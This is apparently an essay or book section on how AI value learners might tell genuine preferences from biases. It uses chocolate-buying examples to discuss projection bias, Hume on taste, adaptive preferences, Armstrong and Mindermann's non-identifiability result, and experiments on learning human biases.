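People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack for delivery a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten (peanuts in a crunchy coating).

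The researchers approached some people just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also told each person which of these times the snack would arrive. This gave four groups of 50. A week later they returned with all the snacks and asked people what they wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit a week ahead | Fruit choosers who then switched |
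|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% |

Among people who would be hungry at delivery, 22% of those who were hungry when they chose picked fruit, compared with 44% of those who were full. Among people who would be full at delivery, the figures were 56% and 74%. Hunger this afternoon is a poor guide to what someone will want after lunch next week, so the difference of about 20 percentage points in each group looks like an error.

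Economists now call it projection bias. In a model that Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin published in 2003, the value a person expects something to have is

(1 − *α*) × its value in her future state + *α* × its value in her present state.

If *α* is 0, she predicts perfectly, and if it is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does now. Suppose the nut bar is worth £3 to Leila when she is hungry and £2 when she is full, and *α* is 0.4. If she is hungry when she shops for a bar to eat after lunch, she will value it at £2.40, which is 40p too much. The Amsterdam percentages imply an *α* of a little under 0.4, because present hunger moved choices by about 20 points and future hunger by about 32. The figure is rough, because Read and van Leeuwen found no statistically significant difference in size between the two effects.

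The last column of the table shows that about 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit took an unhealthy snack when the snacks arrived, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen do not think the people who switched from fruit had mispredicted their desires. Those who were hungry on both occasions could tell how hungry they would be from how they already felt, and most of the fruit choosers in this group still switched, though there were only 11 of them.

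Their explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In their example, a healthy snack gives 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives 100 each time. The person counts any future benefit at half its value. If she is about to eat, the healthy snack scores 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so she picks the unhealthy one. If she chooses a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the scores are 112.5 and 100 and she picks the healthy one. Her liking for the unhealthy snack is the same both times, and she may know that she will be tempted.

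It is unclear which choice a value learner should follow. Many economists regard the extra weight on the present as irrational, which favours the plan. But some philosophers argue that it may be reasonable for a person to care less about her later self, because it is only loosely connected to her present one. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, though a system could ask people whether they want to be held to their plans.

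Later Dutch studies found less switching. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes one in which about half the participants intended to choose fruit and 27% switched to a candy bar or a waffle a week later. For *Predictors of the consistency between healthy snack choice intentions and actual behaviour*, Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis (2009) asked 538 people to pick a snack on paper and offered them real ones the next day. Of those who had picked a healthy snack, 24% did not pick a healthy one the second time. The real snacks were different from those on paper, so some people may just have disliked the new healthy ones.

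These problems matter little when Leila buys a familiar bar to eat straight away. She is more likely to make a mistake with an unfamiliar flavour or a large order for later. Read and Loewenstein found in 1995, for example, that people expected to want more variety in their snacks than they did when the time came. A value learner should treat a bar she buys every week as better evidence of her preferences than a trolley she filled while hungry.

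### Trained palates

Hume denied that reason could overrule the passions, but he thought some people were better judges of beauty than others. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume's standard of taste is the shared verdict of critics with this kind of fine perception, good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

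If Hume is right, a chocolate expert might be able to tell Leila that her £3 is a mistake, but the men in the story were right about a matter of fact, which was what the wine contained. If an expert tells Leila that the hazelnuts are slightly rancid, she may notice it and stop enjoying the bar, in which case he has given her information. If she notices it and still likes the bar, his verdict shows that it is a poor example of its kind, and she can accept that and keep buying it. Hume himself accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, as when a man loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

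Training can also change what a person likes. Suppose Sam prefers sweet milk chocolate, takes a tasting course and comes to prefer a bitter dark bar. Stigler and Becker would say that he has the same taste and more skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the refinement of taste is hard to understand unless preferences really change. On either account, what Sam likes after the course is weak evidence of what he would have enjoyed before it. It shows what he could learn to enjoy, and he can decide separately whether that is worth the effort.

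He may also have learned only to like what his teacher likes. The philosopher Elijah Millgram imagined a car salesman who makes himself fond of useless accessories so he can sell them. After he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car full of them, but he does not act on his fondness because he remembers how he acquired it. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine. A cultivated taste is more convincing if the person knows how she acquired it and keeps it after the course ends, when there is nobody to impress.

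### Tastes that scarcity has shaped

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, built an argument on the fable in "Sour Grapes", his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if people have stopped wanting what that society denies them.

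Suppose Sofia grew up in a family that could not afford nuts. She now says she doesn't care for them and would pay £1 for a chocolate bar with or without them. More money alone would not change her answer, because she no longer wants the nuts. If she still wanted them and only a low income were holding her bid down, more money would raise it.

Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation, which people don't notice in themselves, from a deliberate decision to accept one's circumstances. One sign of unnoticed adaptation is that the old desire returns when the option becomes available. A value learner could test for this by offering Sofia nut bars at the price of plain ones for a few months. If she ended up bidding £3, her indifference might have been sour grapes. But food preferences come partly from habit, so the trial might have created her liking for nut bars rather than revealed it.

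A defender of taste can reply that every liking has a history. Leila may love hazelnuts because her grandmother kept pralines in a drawer, and nobody would discount her bid for that reason. The objection has to be the narrower one that Sofia lost interest *because* she could not have nut bars, and never chose to lose it. Even then, the sensible response is to make nut bars available to her and let her decide. The problem matters more when the good is schooling or medical care, because a system that took modest requests at face value would offer the least to the people who had been deprived the longest.

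### Paying to avoid someone

The defence of Leila's taste faces a different problem when a customer will pay a white shopkeeper £3 for a bar of chocolate but a Black shopkeeper only £2 for the same bar. Becker analysed such customers in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), twenty years before his paper with Stigler, and described them as having a taste for discrimination. A customer with this taste acts as if a price *p* from the seller he dislikes were *p*(1 + *d*), where *d* measures the strength of his aversion. Here *d* is 0.5, so he treats the Black shopkeeper's price of £2 as if it were £3.

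Becker's analysis shows what the customer gives up to indulge his aversion, but it does not treat the aversion as an error. Part of the aversion may rest on false beliefs, such as that one shop is dirtier, and learning the facts could remove that part. The rest might remain however much he learned. He could even say that he is buying the whole encounter and not just the bar.

Armstrong observes that a prejudice has the same formal type as a preference. Both rank some options above others, so a system can't tell them apart by form alone. He adds that people often regard their prejudices as reactions they don't endorse and would rather be without. Philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a second-order preference. If the customer is ashamed of his aversion, a value learner can discount it on the basis of his own second-order preference.

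That does not help with a customer who is content to be prejudiced. Harsanyi's answer was to exclude antisocial preferences, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the calculation of what is best for society. His ethics starts from goodwill towards everyone, but he thought that goodwill towards a person did not require helping him hurt somebody else. The customer may know exactly what he wants, but other people still have no duty to provide it.

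Harsanyi's rule depends on motives, but an innocent taste can also cause harm. Leila wishes no one harm, yet the cocoa in her favourite bar may come from a farm that uses child labour. Her liking for the bar is still a genuine preference. The children's interests are a reason not to satisfy it with cocoa produced that way.

### What lies behind the liking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a value learner should look for the reasons behind all preferences. Those reasons matter when the options change. If Leila pays £3 for the crunch, she may also like a bar with toasted rice. If she pays it for the protein, she may prefer a smooth bar with almond butter. Her purchases of nut bars and plain bars fit both explanations.

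The paper proposes to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as flavour, health and cost, then weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses. Sometimes she cannot weigh two values against each other, and then she has no settled preference for a system to learn. The stages also distinguish taste from preference more exactly. Tom's love of hazelnuts belongs to the first stage, and he decides to buy the plain bar after weighing that love against his allergy.

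Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, goes further and would not count some choices as preferences. He grants that revealed preferences are detailed, cover every part of life, show what people do when they have to give something up, and don't require people to be eloquent. But people also choose things because they are misinformed or have no decent alternative. In his example, Janet takes a miserable job because she sees no other way to feed her children. Counting this as a preference for the job would reward an employer for her lack of options.

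Edelman looks for a person's values in what she habitually pays attention to when she chooses. Some of these habits are only means to an end, like watching the road to avoid a crash. He calls the others values, because she regards them as part of a good life or a good relationship, like being honest with friends. In interviews, he asks whether she would hand the task to a clone that could get the same results. She would gladly let the clone watch the road, but she would not want it to be honest with her friends for her. He calls a choice meaningful if such values guided it, and he proposes that welfare calculations and recommender systems count only meaningful choices.

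The proposal handles Janet well, but it is less convincing for chocolate. Leila looks for hazelnuts on the label because she enjoys eating them. She would let a clone do the looking, as long as she got to eat the bar. By Edelman's test, her search is a means to an end, so her purchase might not count as meaningful, even though nothing is wrong with it. Edelman also admits that his method demands more introspection and fluency than revealed preference does and is much harder to verify. The choices of people who can't explain themselves well could count for less.

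A defender of taste can add that sometimes a person's only reason for choosing something is that they like it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows for this, since it counts desires among people's reasons. The reasons people give may also be less reliable than their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that people often form an overall preference first, then work out which features they must have liked. If Leila says she buys nuts for the protein but never buys any other food for that reason, her purchases are the better guide. For everyday tastes, it seems best to consider both what people buy and what they say about it, and to check each against the other.

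### Hers, informed, and worth serving

Much of the disagreement about taste comes from treating three questions as one.

The first question is whether the preference is the person's own. Leila's liking for hazelnuts is, and so is the prejudiced customer's aversion. Sofia's indifference to nuts is a harder case. We can't answer this question from purchase records alone, because a bias that an algorithm doesn't account for can look exactly like a taste.

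Whether a preference is well informed depends on what the person knows about the product and about how she will feel when she uses it. The hungry shopper ordering food for next week really is hungry, but she misjudges how much she will want the food when she eats it. More experience or a better label can correct such mistakes, and economists can use well-informed buyers to estimate how much demand would remain if everyone were well informed.

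Whether anyone should satisfy the preference also depends on other people. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* describes a problem with adding up preferences, even well-informed ones. If Leila wants her daughter to enjoy a nut bar, a planner who counts both Leila's wish and the daughter's enjoyment counts the daughter's welfare twice. The article concludes that Harsanyi's reasoning should have led him to count happiness instead. De Vita wants comparisons of people's welfare to rest on something other than their own preferences. Neither proposal implies that Leila is wrong about hazelnuts. A system that orders snacks for her daughter's school should order plain bars if a pupil has Tom's allergy, however certain it is that Leila loves hazelnuts.

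## Two buyers who bid alike for different reasons

Leila bids £3 for a bar with hazelnuts and £1 for one without. Suppose a random number changes her bid by just as much. In a model he published in 2019, Armstrong asked what would justify calling the effect of the nuts a preference and the effect of the number a bias.

The buyer in the model watches a short film and then says how much she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, a character who is wondering what to pay for the bar spins a wheel, which lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats the bar, and the buyer sees whether it has nuts. She bids £1 if the wheel lands on £0.01 or the bar has no nuts, and £3 if the wheel lands on £100 or the bar has nuts.

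Armstrong supposes she has two internal parts, a modeller and an assessor. Both receive the film and the question about price. The modeller sends the assessor a list of the key variables, the assessor sends back a price, and the modeller bids that price.

After the wheel film, Leila's modeller sends the assessor only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. The assessor has also received the film, so it answers £1 or £3 depending on where the wheel stopped. After the other film, the modeller sends the question and a variable *n*, which is 1 if the bar has nuts and 0 if it doesn't. The assessor answers £3 if *n* is 1 and £1 if it is 0.

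To call the wheel's effect a mistake, Armstrong needs a normative assumption as well as this difference in wiring. A normative assumption is a premise about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and it cannot be learned by observing behaviour. He assumes that any variable the modeller leaves off its list is irrelevant to the buyer's reward function. The wheel changed Leila's bid without being on the list, so its effect is a bias. The nuts were on the list, so their effect is probably a preference.

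A second buyer, Victor, makes the same four bids. After the wheel film, his modeller passes the number, £0.01 or £100, to the assessor. After the other film, it sends only the question, and the nuts affect the assessor directly. By the same assumption, Victor wants to pay more after high numbers, and the effect of nuts on his bids is a bias. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but would not call Victor human. A value learner given only the bids would have to treat Leila and Victor alike.

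### One set of bids, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy *π* states what she would do in every situation.
- The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants it.
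- The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy. It stands for her reasoning, including all her biases.

Someone with planner *p* and reward function *R* behaves according to *π* = *p*(*R*). Any pair (*p*, *R*) that satisfies this equation fits her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already has the complete policy *π*, so watching her for longer would add no information.

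Even if we know *π*, we can't infer *R* from it. There is a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it is given, so everything Leila does is compatible with any reward function, even one that values only stale bread. This planner is absurd, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- An indifferent planner produces *π* whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. On this account Leila wants nothing.
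- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She fails at everything she wants.

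Every sensible pair (*p*, *R*) also has an opposite, (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, so a person who wants the opposite of what Leila wants, and always works against her own wants, behaves just as Leila does.

All six explanations below produce the same four bids.

| Explanation | What the buyer wants | How she turns it into bids | Effect of the number | Effect of the nuts |
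|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Chocolate, especially with nuts | Sensibly, but numbers distort her bids | Bias | Preference |
| Victor | To pay more after high numbers | Sensibly, but nuts distort his bids | Preference | Bias |
| Greedy | To make exactly these bids | Perfectly | Preference | Preference |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habit | Neither | Neither |
| Anti-greedy | To make any bids but these | By always doing what she least wants | Error | Error |
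| Leila's mirror image | The opposite of what Leila wants | By working against her wants, with the same distortion from numbers | Error that happens to help her | Error |

A learner that picks the wrong row can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Suppose a system acts for Leila, and its possible results score from 0 to 10 on *R*. If it scores 7, it falls short by 3. If she wants the opposite, the same result scores −7 and the best possible score is 0, so it falls short by 7. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5 whatever the system does. For any policy, some reward function compatible with Leila's behaviour makes the regret at least half of the worst possible.

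Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best, so a learner can ignore that ambiguity. A perfectly rational person's behaviour in one setting may fit several reward functions, but watching her in enough settings can narrow them down. More settings don't necessarily help when the person may be irrational, because the learner can attribute whatever she does in each new one to the planner instead of the reward function.

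We can know everything about how a simple agent works and still not know what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. The switch might be coercive brain surgery that makes the agent act against its wishes. It might free the agent from an obligation, so that it can press the button it prefers. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent's full program is the same in all three cases.

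### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems promising here, since a buyer who likes nuts sounds simpler than one who hates chocolate and always acts against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of the pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

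By this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. One short instruction, applying *p* to *R*, recovers *π* from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than *π* itself. A program that has *π* needs only a few more lines to build any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever *π* does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, because they differ only by two minus signs.

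These steps are proved for any programming language that can express the few extra instructions briefly, as most ordinary languages can. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for Leila's true planner and reward function, but that would build the answer into the choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they support this with arguments rather than a proof. A sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. They ask, for example, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In Ariely and colleagues' class of 55 students, that difference could easily have been chance, but a full account of a buyer still needs some figure for each good. They add that cultures and individuals differ in what they judge rational. In one study they cite, some people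 changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever made the judgement as well as about the buyer. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

The problem remains even if the conjecture is false. The proved part means that no sensible pair can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than a small margin. But even a small margin can make a large difference in probability. In the usual way of turning simplicity into odds, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a margin of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times more likely than another.

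Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that adding the program's running time to the measure of simplicity makes no difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but they argue that it would allow mixtures, such as a buyer who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

One could object that the same argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and someone could replace the laws with a long list of everything that ever happens. If simplicity rules out that list, perhaps it can also rule out the degenerate planners. One reply is that simplicity helps predict people, but the simplest program that predicts Leila may contain nothing that corresponds to a planner or a reward function. That doesn't matter for prediction, but a value learner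 has to separate the two correctly, because it will set the planner aside and act on the reward function alone. Armstrong similarly says in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that people take what he calls the preference stance towards someone to find out what she wants, not to predict her better.

### What the buyer was weighing

One way to tell such buyers apart is to examine how they reach their decisions, as the modeller and assessor allow. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair. She calls, and either of two programs could have produced that action. If she wants to win his money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter him by losing, her program estimates that chance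 from his confident betting and calls if it is below half.

This works only if the variables mean what their labels suggest. A programmer can name a variable "cards", but someone studying a brain has to decide what each pattern of activity stands for. A brain also may not divide into a modeller and an assessor. If a researcher draws the boundary between them in a different place, a variable can move on or off the list, and that changes the verdict.

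Anchoring may also be harder to detect than the model implies. On one account discussed earlier, a high number makes a buyer think of a bar's real merits, such as a handmade filling. Her modeller would then put the filling on its list, and under Armstrong's assumption, the extra £2 would count as a preference. The assumption is right about the variable, because she does like handmade fillings. But it misses the error, which is that a random number determined which merits she considered.

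The assumption fails in the opposite direction when someone has a real liking for something she hasn't noticed. Suppose Leila always enjoys one brand more because it contains a pinch of salt, but she has never noticed the salt. The salt affects her assessor but isn't on the list, so under the assumption her extra bid counts as a bias. If someone told her about the salt, she would probably be glad to know which bars to look for.

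Simple tests would help in both cases. A system could show Leila the same full description of the bar after high and low numbers and check whether the gap in her bids shrinks. It could also tell her about the salt and let her bid again. Both tests assume that her bid is more trustworthy when she has the relevant facts in front of her. This normative assumption is more plausible than the original one, and applying it doesn't require knowing what she is thinking.

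### What she thinks moves her

Armstrong's next proposal is to use the buyer's model of herself. Suppose Leila values a bar at £2, but she adds a penny to her bid for each point by which a random number exceeds 50, and subtracts a penny for each point below. She bids £2.34 after seeing 84 and £1.62 after seeing 12. When she plans ahead, she expects to bid £2 whatever the number is. This prediction is wrong, but Armstrong suggests treating it as the correct account of what she values. The gap between her expected bid and her actual bid is then the bias.

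The evidence is stronger if the buyer acts to prevent the influence. Armstrong gives her a way to stop her future self from seeing the number. She uses it whenever she knows that numbers influence her and otherwise leaves things as they are, which suggests that she opposes the influence. Leila, by contrast, does not cover the list of ingredients to stop herself from finding out about the hazelnuts.

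This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a bias, since it depends on the buyer's own objection, not on which part of her handled a variable. It would also give the right answer about Victor if he wanted to see the number because he cared about it.

But people also block information for other reasons. Suppose Leila would pay less for a bar if she read that children had harvested the cocoa, so she avoids reading the label. By this test, her concern for the children is a bias that she opposes in herself. More likely, she cares about them and wants to enjoy her chocolate without feeling guilty. A system would need to know why she avoided the label, which is the kind of question the test was supposed to answer.

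A self-model can also cause the error. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, hungry office workers chose next week's snack as if their appetite would last. If a value learner took that expectation as a correct account of what they wanted, it would treat their hunger as informative and the choice they made later, when they were less hungry, as the mistake.

People also don't always have a single self-model to consult. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people failed to see their own biases. A person may change her mind for good reasons as she learns more, and never know when she has finished. If she objects to an influence, that is good evidence that it is a bias, especially if she still objects after she understands how it works. If she doesn't object, that is much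 weaker evidence that it isn't a bias, because she may never have noticed it.

### What other people would say

Most readers know at once that Victor's preferences are strange. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong attributes this to how people understand each other. If someone turns red, shouts and throws a punch, almost everyone concludes he is angry. People also agree that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. They can't have learned this from behaviour alone, since behaviour fits any reward function. He suggests that people use similar mental machinery to assess each other, and that it is largely the same machinery they use on themselves. His normative assumption is that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality gives us some information about that other person.

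Research on how people read choices supports part of this. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, suggest that an observer works backwards from a choice to the wants that would have made it likely. In their example, Alice picks a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If hers is the only box with a cookie, she may not care for aubergine at all. The model uses Bayes's rule:

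P(wants | choice) = P(choice | wants) × P(wants) ÷ P(choice)

The term P(choice | wants) is the planner, and the observer has to assume it. In one version, the person is more likely to choose options with higher utility but sometimes picks a worse one. Jern and colleagues asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item, and the model's predictions matched their rankings. In another experiment, participants did not expect the people they were judging to be perfect maximisers. People do seem to share a planner, though the experiments can't show that it is the right one.

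Agreement is harder to interpret when people share a taste as well as a way of reasoning. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) studied how well people learn what someone else likes to eat in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*. Thirty-one hungry participants first bid for snacks, then tried to learn which snack another person had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw every pair 30 times and earned a penny for each correct answer. After each guess, the screen showed the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise.

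Participants made more errors when the other person's preference differed from their own. The gap was largest at the start, when they had little information besides their own preferences. By the last ten showings of each pair, they had stopped improving but were still less accurate about preferences they did not share. Modelling of their choices and response times suggested that their own tastes influenced both what they expected at first and how they answered each time.

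The participants did not judge whether a choice was irrational, so the experiment tests Armstrong's proposal only indirectly. Tarantola and colleagues also found a similar effect in 30 people who had to learn the "correct" snack in each pair without being told that it was another person's choice, so a person's own tastes may interfere with learning about snacks in general. The result is still a problem for a value learner that relies on human judges. If people still mispredict an unfamiliar taste after 600 rounds of feedback, they may well take that taste for a mistake after seeing it only once or twice.

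Still, relying on one's own tastes is often sensible. In simulations, artificial learners that used their own preferences did better on average than neutral ones, because people's tastes overlap. For the average pair of snacks in the study, about 70% of participants favoured the same one. So other people's judgements are informative, as Armstrong assumes, but they are least reliable about people with unusual tastes. A designer could reduce this problem by choosing judges with varied tastes and giving more weight to those who share the buyer's background. She should also ask them separately about the number's influence and about whether they would want the nuts themselves.

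### A few labels and a second source

If a system were told what counts as a mistake in a few cases, it might be able to work out the rest. Armstrong considers labels such as "anchoring is a bias in this scenario", "people are at least weakly rational" and "people often overlook options they have never seen". If preferences, beliefs and biases fall into natural groups, a modest number of labels would let an algorithm recognise new members of each. But they may be too entangled for that. Armstrong observes that racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem very different from anchoring and from one another. Some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases.

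Labeling two effects on the chocolate bids might teach a system little about which other effects are biases. Suppose a designer labels the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a preference. The system could learn that numbers should never affect a bid, that only ingredients should, or that nothing outside the bar should. All three rules fit both labels. But under either of the last two, the system would mistake a preference for a bias when a buyer pays extra because the farmers earn a decent wage. Under the first, it would do the same when a buyer pays less after reading the number of calories. More labels could exclude these rules, but only if the designer had thought of such buyers.

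Looking inside the brain doesn't remove the need for labels. In a reply to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that a perfect model of someone's brain would help only if we also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. That function would have to contain the normative assumptions.

A different proposal is to compare what people do with what they approve of. If a person has the same preferences when she acts as when she rates an action, but different biases, then any difference between what she does and what she approves of must come from the biases. For example, people often discount the future more heavily when they act than when they say what they would prefer. Leila might grab a bar at the till every day but approve of a shopping list without one. The prejudiced customer who is ashamed of paying a Black shopkeeper less would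 also be doing something they disapprove of.

Two recent methods use a similar structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) learns one shared reward function from several experts who plan different distances ahead. In simple simulated tasks, the learned rewards mostly carried over well to similar new tasks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a robot learn from an initial set of demonstrations and a further set that targets what it has misunderstood. People attend to different features in the two sets, so the method uses a separate measure for each set of how rationally the person handled each feature, but assumes the same underlying reward for both.

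The comparison depends heavily on that assumption of a shared reward. Without it, a difference between two sets of behaviour could mean that the person wanted different things. The comparison also doesn't show which set better reflects the person's preferences. Leila may approve of the list without chocolate because she wants to seem disciplined, and her daily purchase may better reflect what she prefers.

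Some biases affect both people's bids and their approval of those bids. If Leila has just seen a high number, she may bid £3 for a bar and then approve of the bid because the number also influenced her judgement. Comparing the two would then show no conflict. The comparison would work better if she rated the bid the next day, without the number in front of her. A learner that collects approval separately, under different conditions, could therefore need fewer labels, although nobody yet knows how many fewer.

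### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers have also tried to learn a person's biases along with her wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by cases like that of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An algorithm built on the false assumption that she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

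They knew of the impossibility result and added assumptions to get around it. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the learner knows what she wanted in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and others misjudged their chances of slipping. They also tested a version of each kind that made random errors.

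A neural network played the part of the planner. Shah and colleagues inferred each person's reward function through it, planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned. These are the averages over all 12 kinds of simulated person:

| How the network got its model of the person | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed she was optimal | 67.0% |
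| Assumed she was optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned her planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from optimal planning, then adjusted to her behaviour | 86.4% |
| Adjusted to her behaviour without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases did better than assuming either standard model. The last row fits the theory, since a learner that made no assumption about how well a person pursues her goals correctly inferred almost nothing about what she wanted.

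But the neural network was an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the calculation beat both learning methods for all six kinds of person who made no random errors. For the optimal person, it earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the method that used known rewards. They concluded that the loss from the approximate planner was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the calculation did very badly with some of the people who made random errors. Its average over all 12 kinds of person was 71.9%, well below both learning methods.

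Later work has largely removed the technical obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that the network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up, but a robot trained on the inferred rewards still brought the object 82% of the way there on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

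The network can even learn from behaviour that is consistently wrong. If a demonstrator always reaches for a point on the opposite side from the one it wants, the network can learn to reverse the error. The system might be able to correct for anchoring in the same way if it knew which number a buyer had just seen.

The difficulty for chocolate is the training data. In a simulation, the programmer knows the rewards because she sets them, but nobody has a collection of real purchases labelled with what each buyer truly wanted. To label them, someone would have to decide that the bid after the wheel was wrong and the bid for nuts was right, so the labels would contain the normative assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues also require the people in the training data to err in the same way as the people the system later serves, and they leave estimating rewards from human signals, such as preferences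 or facial expressions, to future work.

A wrong model of the buyer can lead to wrong conclusions about what the buyer wants. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect behaviour model almost always produces incorrect rewards. They also cite Hong and colleagues, who showed that in some settings with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. These are worst cases, and a somewhat wrong reward function can still lead to good decisions.

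A bias can help a learner infer what someone wants, if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers. A learner that knows she is over-optimistic can work out what she wants, while one that thinks she is rational may conclude that she doesn't mind the hole.

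Most practical systems still assume that people are roughly rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. It finds that both fields assume people maximise expected reward, with random-looking departures, and that both face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The assumption can still be good enough for some purposes. The paper describes a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers make the same kinds of trip many times and soon find out if a road is slow. Someone who bids for a box of chocolates after seeing a random number gets much less feedback, because she never finds out what she would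 have bid without it.

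## A rude seller and an expensive beer

It is harder to judge whether the effect of the seller's manners shows a preference or a mistake than it is for the random number or the nuts. Armstrong called this case debatable in *Three anchorings*, and he did not test his prediction that people would pay a rude seller less.

Suppose Nadia would pay a polite seller up to £3 for a chocolate bar and a rude one up to £2. She may want £1 off to make up for a few unpleasant minutes, or she may not want her money to go to a man who treats people badly. Either would be a preference, though not one about chocolate. She may instead suspect that a rude seller is also careless with his stock, a belief she could check by eating the bar. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested the opposite belief, that a rude seller who stays in business must have very good chocolate. Armstrong doubted that people would reason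 this way in an experiment.

The man may also have put her in a bad mood, so that she would now bid less for an umbrella in the shop next door. This explanation is the closest to anchoring, because she would not accept his rudeness as a reason to pay less for someone else's umbrella.

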